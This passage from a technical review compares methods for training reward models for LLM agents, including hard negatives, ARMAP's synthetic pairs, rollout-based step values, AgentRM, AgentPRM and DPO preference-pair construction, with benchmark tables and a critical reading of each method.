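Random swaps produce mostly easy negatives. Suppose the agent has found 15 types of object in a kitchen, including the correct one. If the program draws the incorrect object from all 82 types, about 83% of the draws will be missing from the list of found objects. The reward model can reject all of these by comparing the answer with the feedback, without using the instruction. This comparison is useful when the instruction and the feedback use different words. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the instruction says "cup",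 the agent has found only a mug, and the EPO-trained policy correctly proposes the mug where the baseline proposes a cup. But a fine-tuned policy that receives the same list will mostly propose objects on it. The reward model then has to choose between listed objects, such as an apple and a mug, and only about one object swap in six trains it to do this.

Drawing negatives from the list would make them harder but would also produce more false negatives. In the kitchen with two knives, the chance of drawing the second knife would rise from one in 81 to one in 14.

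Xiao and colleagues used the reward model's own mistakes as hard negatives. They trained a first version on the agent's proposals, ran it on further actions derived from descriptions of the elements on the screen, and kept the incorrect ones it accepted. They made negative examples of whole trajectories by cutting successful attempts short, inserting steps from another task in the same app, or adding unnecessary steps after the task was complete. The full training set had about 232,000 positives and 284,000 negatives.

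On a test set that Xiao and colleagues built themselves, the trained reward model had an F1 score of 79.6 for single steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was prompted but not trained for the task, scored 72.9, and the same 7-billion-parameter model before training scored 56.6. Most of the negatives in the test set came from the same procedures as those in the training set, so the comparison favours the trained model. When the reward model picked the best of ten actions at each step, a 3-billion-parameter agent completed 10.2% of tasks, up from 7.5%, and a 7-billion-parameter agent completed 16.2%, up from 14.7%. These gains are much smaller than one might expect from the difference in F1.

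The policy's own failures are another source of negatives. Their advantage is that they contain mistakes the policy actually makes, but they are not necessarily close to success. *Co-Evolving Agents* (Jung, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was supposed to grow a lemon in ScienceWorld. It put seeds into pots of water, then spent most of its remaining steps waiting or trying invalid actions. A model can learn to reject such an attempt without learning much about growing lemons.

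Their remedy is to train a second agent to produce failed attempts that come close to success. Both agents start from the same fine-tuned model and attempt the tasks. The environment scores each attempt between 0 and 1, and anything below 1 is a failure. Jung and colleagues then pair up failures and use DPO to train the second agent to prefer the one with the higher score. The attempts it learns to produce become negatives for the first agent. In the lemon task, one such attempt collected the soil, planted the seeds and handled the pollination correctly, and went wrong only in the last step.

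Jung and colleagues counted a failure as a hard negative if it scored above 0.6. They would have preferred a threshold of 0.7 or 0.8, but fewer than 1% of attempts scored that high. Hard negatives made up 14.1% of attempts in ScienceWorld and 25.0% in WebShop, up from 5.4% and 22.7% with ETO, an earlier method that pairs the agent's own failures with expert trajectories. With Llama 2 7B, the average score rose from 55.5 to 62.0 on new ScienceWorld tasks and from 63.0 to 66.7 in WebShop. As a control, they replaced the failure agent with a second agent of the same size, trained on expert trajectories in the usual way. The WebShop score was then only 62.8, so the improvement did not come from having two agents alone.

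This is good evidence that near misses are useful in training, but only indirect evidence about reward models. Jung and colleagues used the negatives to train the policy itself and took the labels from the environment's score. A developer who needs a reward model because the environment gives no such score could not easily tell a near miss from a success.

It can be hard to tell why a plan narrowly failed, even when it has a score. In one WebShop task, the agent had to buy a machine-washable curtain, 52 by 90 inches, for under $60. Jung and colleagues describe the failure agent finding a washable curtain within the budget, choosing the right size and buying it. The environment gave it 0.75, and their description includes no reason for the lost 0.25. There may have been a real fault, or the curtain may have been acceptable. The closer negative examples come to success, the more of them are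 likely to be correct plans labeled as incorrect.

### ARMAP's reward data without annotation

All of these methods except EPO's low-level training start from annotated solutions. ARMAP does without them. Chen and colleagues argue that judging whether a trajectory fulfils a request is usually easier than producing one that does, and that a reward model should therefore be easier to train than a policy. They produce the training data in four steps:

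1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads an observation from the environment and invents a task.
2. An agent based on the same model attempts the task. It often fails, or does something else.
3. The language model reads the resulting trajectory and rewrites the task to match what the agent did. The trajectory is now a positive for the new task.
4. The language model changes some of the actions so that the trajectory no longer meets the requirements. The altered version becomes the negative.

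The third step turns failures into correct examples by rewriting the task to match what the agent did. If an agent tries to wash an apple and ends up washing a mug, its trajectory is a poor answer to the original request but a good answer to "wash a mug". The environment supplies the observations but does not confirm that the agent fulfilled the rewritten task, so the labels depend on the language model's reading of the trajectory. If the model misreads it, the training set will contain a false positive.

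The altered actions make some negative trajectories harder to recognize than others. In a WebShop example, the task is to buy two speakers with a resistance of 4 ohms and a power of 6 watts for under $50. The positive trajectory ends with the right speakers at $28.36. The negative is hard to recognize because it ends with similar speakers at $42.66 that also have a resistance of 4 ohms, but a power of 20 watts. In a ScienceWorld example, the task is to find a jug, and a reward model could reject the negative without knowing the task because it includes attempts to connect a painting to the kitchen and the agent to a bathtub.

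Chen and colleagues generated 2,436 pairs for WebShop and 4,064 for ScienceWorld. They used these to train VILA, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, with an extra layer that returns the score. They then combined the reward model with agents based on four language models, none of which they fine-tuned, and let the agents explore up to ten trajectories per task. One search method was best-of-N, applied to complete trajectories. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, in which the agent builds a tree of partial trajectories and extends those with high predicted rewards or those it has rarely visited. The baseline was greedy decoding, a single attempt in which the agent always takes its most probable action.

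The table gives average scores out of 100 for greedy decoding, best-of-N and tree search, in that order. "Familiar" and "new" refer to ScienceWorld's seen and unseen test scenarios.

| Agent's language model | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 50.4 / 62.0 / 66.8 | 57.2 / 57.3 / 58.2 | 55.1 / 57.0 / 55.9 |
| Llama 8B | 57.7 / 59.3 / 60.2 | 29.9 / 35.7 / 32.5 | 23.8 / 28.1 / 24.9 |
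| Mistral 7B | 37.2 / 54.4 / 58.2 | 21.1 / 24.5 / 30.0 | 19.6 / 21.2 / 23.4 |
| Phi 3.8B | 42.4 / 52.1 / 53.7 | 9.5 / 20.0 / 28.3 | 6.5 / 17.0 / 24.3 |

The reward model helped in every case, but by very different amounts. Tree search roughly tripled the smallest agent's score in familiar ScienceWorld scenarios but added one point to the largest agent's. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reward model can help weaker agents more because they produce more bad trajectories. In ALFWorld, where they trained on about 1,600 pairs, best-of-N raised the success rate from 18% to 30% on one set of tasks and from 30% to 45% on another. With GPT-4o as the agent and five trajectories per task, the same rates rose from 82% to 84% and from 90% to 95%.

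They also compared the two losses by training the reward model to predict 1 for positives and 0 for negatives instead of comparing them in pairs. The pairwise loss did better in all 16 comparisons on ScienceWorld. With Llama 70B and best-of-N, it scored 57.3 against 47.2 in familiar scenarios and 57.0 against 43.3 in new ones. The classifier's choices were worse than a single randomly sampled trajectory, which scored 53.9 and 50.6. Ma and Collins's theory may explain this. The binary loss gives correct results only if the model can also fit the right constant for each prompt, whereas this constant cancels out in a pairwise comparison. Much of what a classifier learns from a few thousand trajectories may be the general level of the scores for each task, which doesn't affect the ranking. It is unclear how far this applies to EPO, where the candidates are a few words long and the feedback and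 task are the same for all three examples.

Chen and colleagues conclude that ARMAP also works with little data, because scores fell only moderately when they trained on a fifth or a twenty-fifth of the pairs, but the comparison with greedy decoding is less favourable. With Llama 8B in familiar ScienceWorld scenarios, best-of-N scored 35.7 with all the pairs, 31.4 with a fifth and 29.3 with a twenty-fifth (about 160 pairs), while greedy decoding scored 29.9 without a reward model. With Llama 70B, even a fifth of the pairs gave only 52.1, below the greedy score of 57.2. With the smallest training set, only the weakest agents still improved on their greedy scores.

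The size of the model that generates the data seems to matter less. When Phi 3.8B produced the training pairs instead of Llama 70B, the Llama 8B agent's score fell only from 35.7 to 34.7. ARMAP therefore does not seem to depend on transferring knowledge from a much larger model.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a reward model is easier to learn than a policy by fine-tuning the same 3-billion-parameter VILA model as a policy on the positive trajectories from the reward model's training data. This policy scored 18.6 in familiar ScienceWorld scenarios. A Phi 3.8B agent that was not fine-tuned but used the reward model scored 20.0 with best-of-N and 28.3 with tree search. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that a policy is harder to learn.

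However, the comparison is uneven because the agent with the reward model could search over up to ten trajectories and submit the best one, while the fine-tuned policy had no search. Even with this advantage, best-of-N scored only 1.4 points higher. The two sides also used different language models to choose actions, and the fine-tuned policy did not learn from the negatives. A fairer test would let the fine-tuned policy produce ten trajectories as well and have the same reward model choose among them. The result shows that a reward model with search can beat a fine-tuned policy without search. This is useful to a developer who cannot fine-tune the agent's model, but it is weak evidence about whether the reward model or the policy is easier to learn.

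In a more even comparison, Chen and colleagues kept the Phi agent and the search methods the same but replaced the trained reward model with Llama 70B, which received two worked examples and rated each trajectory from 0 to 1. The prompted model scored 16.0 with best-of-N and 26.5 with tree search, against 20.0 and 28.3 for the trained one. A reward model trained on about 4,000 synthetic pairs did somewhat better than a general model more than 20 times its size. The gap was small with tree search, and a better prompt might have closed it, but the trained model takes much less compute to run on every trajectory.

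## Scoring intermediate steps by what follows from them

ARMAP's reward model compares finished attempts, so it does not show which step of a failed attempt went wrong. EPO's reward model scores single steps, but it learns which subgoals are right from annotated solutions. Developers can also label a step without annotations by letting the agent continue from it and recording how often the agent finishes the task.

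### Value, correctness and advantage

The value of taking action *a* after history *s* is the final reward *r* to expect if the policy π continues from there:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r \mid s,a\,\big]$$

In ALFWorld, where the final reward is 1 or 0, this is simply the probability that the agent will complete the task. The value of the situation itself, *V*(*s*), is the average of *Q* over the actions the policy might choose. The advantage of an action is how far it lies above or below that average:

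$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the agent is holding the unwashed apple. If it goes to the sink, it completes the task 90% of the time. If it opens the fridge first, it wastes a few steps but completes the task 80% of the time. If the policy chooses the sink in 60% of cases and the fridge in 40%, the average success rate is 0.86.

| Next action | Matches the annotated solution | Value | Advantage |
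|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the sink | yes | 0.90 | +0.04 |
| Open the fridge | no | 0.80 | −0.06 |

A correctness label would mark opening the fridge as wrong, although it does little harm. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentPRM* that correctness suits agents badly for this reason. An agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can usually go back. Leaving a page to log in may look like a move away from the goal, but the agent can't post a comment without logging in. But wasted steps barely lower the value when the step limit is generous. Developers can correct for this with a discount, which multiplies the reward by a number slightly below 1 for each step the agent takes to earn it.

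Value and advantage rank candidates at the same point in a task identically, because *V*(*s*) is the same for all of them. The choice matters when developers add up step rewards over an attempt. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the step reward without changing which policy is best, whereas rewarding the value can produce a worse policy. For example, if each step beside the sink earns 0.9, an agent earns more by waiting there for ten steps than by finishing in three. Advantages remove this incentive. In an environment without randomness or discounting, they add up to the final reward minus the value at the start, whichever route the agent takes.

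### Estimating value from rollouts

The simplest estimate of a step's value is the average final reward over *N* rollouts from that step. The idea is older than language agents. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) cites earlier work that compared candidate moves by continuing each one with the same base policy.

If the agent succeeds in 3 of 4 rollouts, the estimate is 0.75, with a standard error of

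$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{4}} \approx 0.22$$

A rival step with 2 successes in 4 has an estimate of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.25. Its estimate is 0.25 below the first step's 0.75, but the standard error of that gap is about 0.33, so these rollouts are not enough to conclude that the rival is worse. Even if the true values were 0.75 and 0.50, four rollouts each would rank the worse step higher about 13% of the time and produce a tie about 22% of the time. The expected gap would reach two standard errors at about 28 rollouts per step, or 1,400 rollouts for an attempt with 50 steps.

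Some developers use a cruder label. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes a "hard" version, in which a step gets a 1 if any of its rollouts succeeds. Both steps in the example would get the same label. With 16 rollouts, even a step with a 10% success rate would get a 1 in about 81% of cases. The hard label may be tolerable in mathematics, where the question is often whether a partial solution can still be completed, but it seems a poor choice for agents, which can recover from most bad moves.

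According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), labels averaged from rollouts can underrate promising partial solutions so much that a search discards them, and a rollout can reach the right answer by an invalid route.

Running several rollouts from the middle of a task also requires developers to return the environment to that point each time, which is usually possible only in a simulator that can replay the earlier actions. A world model, which is trained to predict the result of an action, can avoid this requirement. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), a world model predicted the results of actions that the agent had not carried out, and a second model, the critic, estimated the value of each result. Training a policy on comparisons of these values raised its success rate from 57.1% to 65.3% in 274 test games.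 When the labels came instead from a majority vote among the policy's own samples, the rate was 56.9%, so the gain came from the predicted consequences and not merely from more training.

### Comparing the agent's steps with an expert's

*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses rollouts to find where an agent departs from a good solution. Its method, IPR, starts with successful trajectories from GPT-4 and an agent fine-tuned on them. The agent receives the first few steps of an expert trajectory and continues on its own. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned agent runs five rollouts after the expert's next action and five after the agent's. If the agent's action scores lower than the expert's by more than a set threshold, and its attempt also ends with a lower reward, IPR treats the action as a mistake and makes a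 preference pair from the expert's continuation and the agent's.

The threshold in ALFWorld was 0.5, so the expert's action needed at least three more successes out of five, which is a sensible guard against noise. In WebShop, which gives partial scores, the threshold was only 0.01. Xiong and colleagues checked their WebShop labels against a separate scoring rule for the shop's pages and found that up to 82% of pairs were in the right order. But they used a threshold of 0.35 for this check, so the pairs they trained on probably contained more mistakes.

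With Llama 2 7B, IPR averaged 69.4 across WebShop, a database task and ALFWorld's two test sets, while plain SFT averaged 60.6. ETO, which compares only whole trajectories, averaged 66.4 and needed about a third of IPR's training time. IPR gets more out of expert trajectories, but it still requires one for every task it trains on.

To run fewer rollouts, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model on 70,000 actions labeled using rollouts and used the model's scores instead. The table shows the WebShop results.

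| Source of step scores | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh rollouts | 71.3 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Trained reward model | 68.9 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| None (ETO) | 67.4 | 68.9 | 66.2 |

The reward model kept about 40% to 75% of the benefit. It did best with Llama 3 8B, although its training data included none of that model's actions.

### Tree search

Running separate rollouts for every step repeats a lot of work, which tree search reduces by letting steps share rollouts. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) builds one tree per task. Each node is a state *s* (the history up to that point) and stores a visit count *N*(*s*) and a value *V*(*s*). The search repeats four operations 40 times.

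**Selection.** Starting at the root, the search moves to the child node with the highest value of

$$V(s_j) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s_{\text{parent}})}{1+N(s_j)}}$$

until it reaches a node without children. The second term is a bonus for nodes with few visits, and Xia and colleagues set *c* to 0.5. Suppose the parent has 20 visits. A child with a value of 0.75 and 11 visits gets about 1.00, while a child with a value of 0.50 and a single visit gets about 1.11. The search therefore explores the less promising child, because it knows so little about it.

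**Expansion.** The policy proposes five next actions from the chosen node. The search merges identical ones, which leaves *k* new nodes.

In the simulation step, the policy continues from each new node to the end of the task, and the final reward becomes the node's first value. Xia and colleagues used one rollout per node, in which the policy always took its most probable action.

**Backup.** The search updates every node on the path back to the root with the values of the new nodes:

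$$V(s) \leftarrow \frac{V(s)\,N(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} V(s_i)}{N(s)+k}, \qquad N(s) \leftarrow N(s)+k$$

If a node has a value of 0.6 after five visits, and three of its four new children lead to success, its value becomes (3 + 3)/9, or about 0.67.

The search returns more often to branches that went well, so a node's average is weighted towards its better continuations and tends to be higher than the value defined above, which is what the policy would achieve on its own. The average is also noisy. Xia and colleagues discarded nodes with fewer than three visits, but three is still very few. A reward model can partly average out the noise because it is trained on the values of many similar states.

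### AgentRM's three scorers

Xia and colleagues compared three ways to get a scorer, all starting from Llama 3 8B. They first fine-tuned a policy on a quarter of the expert trajectories for WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The policy then explored the remaining tasks, about 12,000, without annotations.

The first scorer, the explicit one, learns by regression. It predicts a number for each state, and training reduces the squared difference between that number and the state's value from tree search.

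The implicit scorer needs no step labels. Xia and colleagues sampled 16 complete attempts per task and trained a language model π_θ so that its log-probability ratio to a fixed reference model matched the final reward. The logarithm of an attempt's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its actions, so each step has its own share of the total:

$$r_t = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

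With the paper's β of 0.05, an action that is twice as probable under the trained model as under the reference model scores about 0.035. This score estimates how much the step changed the expected reward, so it is closer to an advantage than to a value.

The third scorer is a prompted judge with no training. It is given all five candidates and picks the one it rates closest to solving the task.

Xia and colleagues tested the scorers on nine tasks, six of which were not in the reward models' training data. Jericho is a set of text adventures, and PDDL is a set of planning games. In ToolQuery, the agent looks up information such as weather and films, and in ToolOperation it edits to-do lists and spreadsheets. The policy was Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning. The first column is for greedy decoding, the next three are for best-of-5, and the last is for beam search with the explicit scorer. The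 beam search samples 25 first actions, keeps the five with the highest scores, and samples five continuations of each, then repeats the selection and sampling until the task ends.

| Task | Greedy | Explicit | Implicit | Judge | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.8 | 62.4 | 60.5 | 55.6 | 64.4 |
| ALFWorld | 51.1 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| ScienceWorld | 48.5 | 50.1 | 35.4 | 29.3 | 51.7 |
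| BabyAI | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 71.2 |
| Jericho | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 | 29.1 |
| PDDL | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 | 41.4 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| ToolQuery | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 | 79.3 |
| ToolOperation | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 | 40.6 |
| Average, weighted by test size | 52.7 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 52.1 | 63.3 |

On average, the explicit scorer was clearly the best, and the judge was slightly worse than no scorer. The individual results are less reliable than the averages because some test sets are tiny. The 28-point gain in Maze, for example, comes from only 25 mazes.

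The explicit scorer lowered the best-of-5 result in PDDL from 37.7 to 33.3, but its mistakes may not explain the whole drop. Best-of-5 needs varied candidates, so the policy has to sample less likely actions, and the average sample may be well below the greedy attempt. Without a score for a random choice among the five, we can't separate this effect from the scorer's mistakes. When Xia and colleagues showed the scorer pairs of PDDL states with clearly different progress, it preferred the more advanced state 65.4% of the time, which is better than guessing. The judge, which had the lowest PDDL score in the table, was right 70.7% of the time.

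The same scorer also worked with other policies. It raised the average score of Llama 3 70B from 62.4 to 74.9, even though all the scorer's training data came from an 8-billion-parameter model. With Qwen2.5 14B, the average rose from 52.1 to 59.3, but the ToolQuery score fell from 80.0 to 48.3. With the smallest policy, Llama 3.2 1B, scores fell on four of the nine tasks. A developer would therefore have to test the scorer with each new combination of policy and task.

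The policy fine-tuned on a quarter of the demonstrations benefited even more. In a different version of ALFWorld, best-of-5 raised its success rate from 71.6% to 94.8% with either trained scorer. The implicit scorer did worse than the other in WebShop (66.4 against 71.0) and ScienceWorld (70.6 against 76.1). A developer with a fairly competent policy might therefore reasonably start with the implicit method, which takes fewer resources.

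Xia and colleagues also varied the explicit scorer's input. Removing the environment's observations lowered its average only from 61.5 to 61.2. Removing the agent's written thoughts as well lowered it to 58.3. The feedback evidently matters much more here for the labels than as input to the scorer, perhaps because the agent's thoughts and actions already reflect most of what it observed.

### Step-level Q-value models

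An earlier method trains the scorer on preferences between steps. In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024) also ran a tree search for each training task. At each step of the best trajectory in the finished tree, they paired the action taken with the alternative that had the lowest value. They then used DPO to train a separate 1.3-billion-parameter model on these pairs, without changing the agent, and used the model's log-probability ratio as the score. In *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) made pairs from search values in a similar way, but used them to train the model that solves the problems.

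The agent proposes five actions at each step and carries out the one with the highest score. With Phi-3-mini as the agent, the average reward rose from 0.30 to 0.61 in WebShop and from 0.20 to 0.35 in HotPotQA, whose questions require several Wikipedia lookups. The WebShop result beat the 0.50 from generating five complete attempts and picking the one with the highest true reward. Choosing at every step lets the agent combine good actions that might not occur together in any of five complete attempts.

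The scorer ordered 83% of new WebShop pairs correctly, but only 67% of new HotPotQA pairs. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference partly to HotPotQA's all-or-nothing reward and partly to their search, which stopped at the first full success. Stopping early saves rollouts but leaves poor estimates for the other branches.

### Two methods called AgentPRM

Two research groups independently chose the name AgentPRM, short for agent process reward model. The first method, which Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, describes, avoids returning the environment to intermediate points. The agent attempts each task several times from the beginning. Whenever several attempts contain the same action after the same history, that step's label is their average discounted reward:

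$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{|G(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau \in G(s,a)} \;\sum_{k\ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

Here *G*(*s*, *a*) is the set of attempts that pass through the step at time *t*, and γ is the discount. This is easy to run in parallel, but the labels vary in quality. Many attempts share the first few steps, but a long history may occur only once, so its label comes from a single outcome.

Choudhury trains the reward model on these averages with cross-entropy, then trains the policy to choose actions with high scores while staying close to its previous version. The improved policy makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. Over three rounds of 10,000 attempts each, a 3-billion-parameter agent's success rate on new ALFWorld tasks rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. It reached 91.0% when the reward model also picked the best of 16 actions at every step. Pairwise training worked about as well as cross-entropy,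 although it could use only the histories from which the agent had tried more than one action.

Noisy labels were a problem in another of Choudhury's experiments. A policy trained from 10,000 attempts fell from about 64% to 32% before it recovered. Adding a reference policy's advantage to the label made the policy improve steadily, to 82%. This comparison favors the combined label, however, because Choudhury estimated the reference policy's values from 70,000 attempts. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a similar combination from work on mathematical reasoning.

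When the environment returns no final reward, a variant called InversePRM learns from expert demonstrations. It treats the expert's steps as positives and the agent's own steps as negatives, and classifies each by the drop in predicted value from one step to the next. In reinforcement learning, this drop equals the reward earned at that step. After two rounds, the agent's success rate was 86.6%, compared with 63.4% for SFT on the same demonstrations. However, InversePRM used 10,000 demonstrations, so it does not solve a shortage of annotated solutions.

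The AgentPRM of Xi and colleagues scores what they call promise and progress. Promise is the value *Q* of a step. Progress is its advantage, which in an environment without randomness is the change in *Q* since the previous step. If *M* is the model's prediction and *Q̂* the label, the loss is

$$\big(M_t - \hat Q_t\big)^2 \;+\; \beta\,\big[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat Q_t - \hat Q_{t-1})\big]^2$$

up to a constant factor on the first term. If the model's predictions are 0.2 too high for two steps in a row, the second term is zero. If one is too high and the next too low, it is large. The output is still an estimate of value, so the progress term does not define a new kind of score. It makes the model pay more attention to changes within an attempt. Performance dropped when Xi and colleagues removed it.

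Their labels require no extra rollouts. They use temporal-difference learning, in which the model's predictions for later steps help to form the label for an earlier one. Without a discount, and with the true reward in place of a prediction at the last step *T*, their formulas work out as

$$\hat Q_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^k M_{t+k} \;+\; \lambda^{T-t}\, r$$

With λ set to 0.95, the final reward makes up 90% of the label two steps before the end and 60% ten steps before it. The rest comes from the model's predictions, which draw on other attempts. A good step in an attempt that failed for some later reason can therefore get a label above zero.

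The table shows the success rates of a Qwen2.5 3B agent, except for BabyAI, where it shows average rewards. The reward models guided a beam search that kept eight candidates and expanded each into eight. TextCraft is a game about crafting Minecraft items from ingredients.

| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
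| Every step labelled with the final reward | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Each test has only 90 to 100 tasks, so the BabyAI difference between the last two rows is weak evidence, but the other two differences are large. Xi and colleagues report that, in best-of-N tests, AgentPRM needed about an eighth of the computing power of the other reward models.

The paper also compares its labels with rollout labels, which took 1.9 times as many tokens in WebShop and 2.8 times as many in BabyAI. Models trained on the rollout labels scored 70.5 and 88.3 in the same beam search. The token saving is convincing, but the difference in quality is harder to interpret because the rollout labels were hard labels, set to 1 if any of 16 rollouts succeeded. Averaging the rollouts might have worked better.

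Beam search requires several copies of the environment in different states, and Choudhury considers it impractical for agents whose actions have uncertain effects. Picking the best of several proposed actions before carrying any of them out doesn't require copies, so it also works in a real kitchen.

### A critique before the score

*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also aims to give credit for good steps in a failed attempt, but uses no rollouts. Its reward model, Agent-RRM, takes a whole trajectory and writes out its reasoning, then a critique of the trajectory's flaws, and then a score between 0 and 1. A larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote all three parts of the training examples. The score is therefore the model's judgment of the attempt rather than an estimate of what would follow from any step.

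The table shows results on the text-only questions in GAIA for agents based on Qwen3 8B.

| Training | GAIA score |
|---|---|
| Reward for correct final answers only | 34.0 |
| Agent-RRM's score added | 36.9 |
| Score and critique added | 43.7 |

With the score alone, the agent answered about three more questions correctly out of roughly a hundred, but it did worse on the medium-difficulty ones. The critique seems to have helped more. In the last version, the agent made a second attempt after reading the critique, and training used both attempts. The agent received no critiques at test time. But this version also trained on twice as many attempts per question, and Fan and colleagues do not separate the two effects in these results. A control in which the agent tried again without a critique would separate them.

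### Labels that go out of date

A step's value depends on the policy that continues from it. Suppose a WebShop agent can begin with a short general query or a long precise one. A weak agent struggles with the many results of the general query, so it succeeds 40% of the time after that query and 60% after the precise one. Once the agent has learned to handle long lists, it might succeed 90% of the time after the general query and 80% after the precise one, which sometimes misses the right product. A preference label based on the earlier success rates was accurate for the weak agent, but training on it now would lead the improved agent to prefer the worse query.

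Choudhury found that the policy's success rate levelled off in each round as the policy moved beyond what the reward model had learned, and that retraining the reward model on new attempts allowed further gains. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a robot that won a prize in a folding competition. The robot's developer records the model's predictions during each attempt and never recomputes them, because they become extreme on attempts the model has already trained on. The developer also reduces older attempts' share of the training data by 2% per training iteration, so that share halves after about 34 iterations.

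IPR instead runs the rollouts in every round with the frozen agent from the start of training, even as the agent in training improves. Its WebShop score rose to 71.3 in the fourth round and fell to 68.1 in the fifth. Xiong and colleagues suspect overfitting, but labels from the outdated agent could also have contributed.

A reward model trained on an earlier policy's attempts can still be useful for ranking a later policy's actions. Choudhury trained one on the first policy's attempts and used it to choose among 16 actions. It raised that policy's success rate only from 64.9% to 67.9%, but raised the next policy's from 73.9% to 84.3%. AgentRM's gains with Llama 3 70B also suggest that older reward models remain useful. The reason may be that a better policy succeeds more often from every step without much change in which steps are best.

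EPO's subgoal labels stay valid as the agent improves, because picking up the apple is the right subgoal at any skill level. Labels from rollouts do not need an annotator, but developers have to run new attempts to keep them current each time the policy improves.

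## Turning scores into preference pairs

DPO trains on preference pairs, so developers with a list of scores must still decide which candidates to pair. Their choice affects how much damage a wrong score can do.

### EPO's pairing algorithm

For each prompt, Zhao and colleagues start with the feedback *F*, the task input *T* and a list of *n* candidates. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Score every candidate with the reward model, using the same *F* and *T* each time.
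2. Sort the candidates from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Take the top candidate as the chosen one.
4. For each remaining candidate, add one pair to the training data, with *F* and *T* as the prompt, the top candidate as chosen and the remaining one as rejected.

This gives *n* − 1 pairs. Suppose the instruction is to pick up the red thing by the sink, and the agent has found an apple, a tomato and a mug. The policy proposes four subgoals, with these illustrative scores:

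| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Pick up apple | 0.90 |
| Pick up tomato | 0.60 |
| Pick up mug | 0.55 |
| Heat apple | 0.10 |

The algorithm pairs picking up the apple with each of the three other subgoals and marks the apple as preferred in every pair. If the instruction refers to the apple, all three pairs are correct. The training data doesn't include the scores, so a pair scored 0.90 and 0.60 counts as much as one scored 0.90 and 0.10.

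Now suppose the instruction means the tomato, so only the second candidate is correct. The pair of apple and tomato is inverted, and training on it teaches the policy to prefer a wrong answer to the right one. The other two pairs each rank one wrong answer above another, so the tomato is never the chosen candidate.

More candidates would not help here. With 20, the algorithm would produce 19 pairs that all choose the apple, because a mistake at the top of the ranking affects every pair for that prompt.

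Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model's labels may be wrong, especially when there is little annotated data. To address this, they add a term to the fine-tuning loss without changing the pairs.

### Other ways to pair the same candidates

Developers could instead use all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs (six in this example), pair only the best candidate with the worst, or discard every pair whose scores differ by less than a set minimum. The table compares these schemes on the four scores above. The last scheme applies a minimum gap of 0.4 to all six pairs. The correct answer is the chosen one in a "right" pair and the rejected one in an "inverted" pair. A "neutral" pair contains two wrong answers.

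| Scheme | Pairs | If the apple is correct | If the tomato is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO (best against each other) | 3 | 3 right | 2 neutral, 1 inverted |
| All pairs | 6 | 3 right, 3 neutral | 2 right, 3 neutral, 1 inverted |
| Best against worst | 1 | 1 right | 1 neutral |
| Minimum gap of 0.4 | 3 | 1 right, 2 neutral | 1 right, 2 neutral |

Using all pairs makes the data less dependent on the top score. If the correct answer is in place *k* of the ranking, it is the chosen answer in *n* − *k* pairs and the rejected one in *k* − 1, so a correct answer in second place is still preferred in most of its pairs. However, many pairs only compare wrong answers with each other.

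Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, object to using all pairs for this reason. They train a model to choose among eight strategies for solving a mathematics problem, and only 7 of the 28 possible pairs include the best strategy. With *n* strategies, the share is 2/*n*. They therefore pair the best strategy with each of the others, as EPO does. They also argue that preferring A to B in one pair and B to C in another gives the model conflicting signals. This seems overstated, since a single ranking satisfies both preferences, but some of the training does go into ordering strategies the model should not use. Their argument assumes that the top-scoring candidate is the best.

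Pairing the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one keeps the pair most likely to be in the right order. This avoids an inverted pair in the tomato example, but only because the tomato isn't ranked last. However, it teaches the policy nothing about choosing between an apple and a tomato, which is the hard part of this task.

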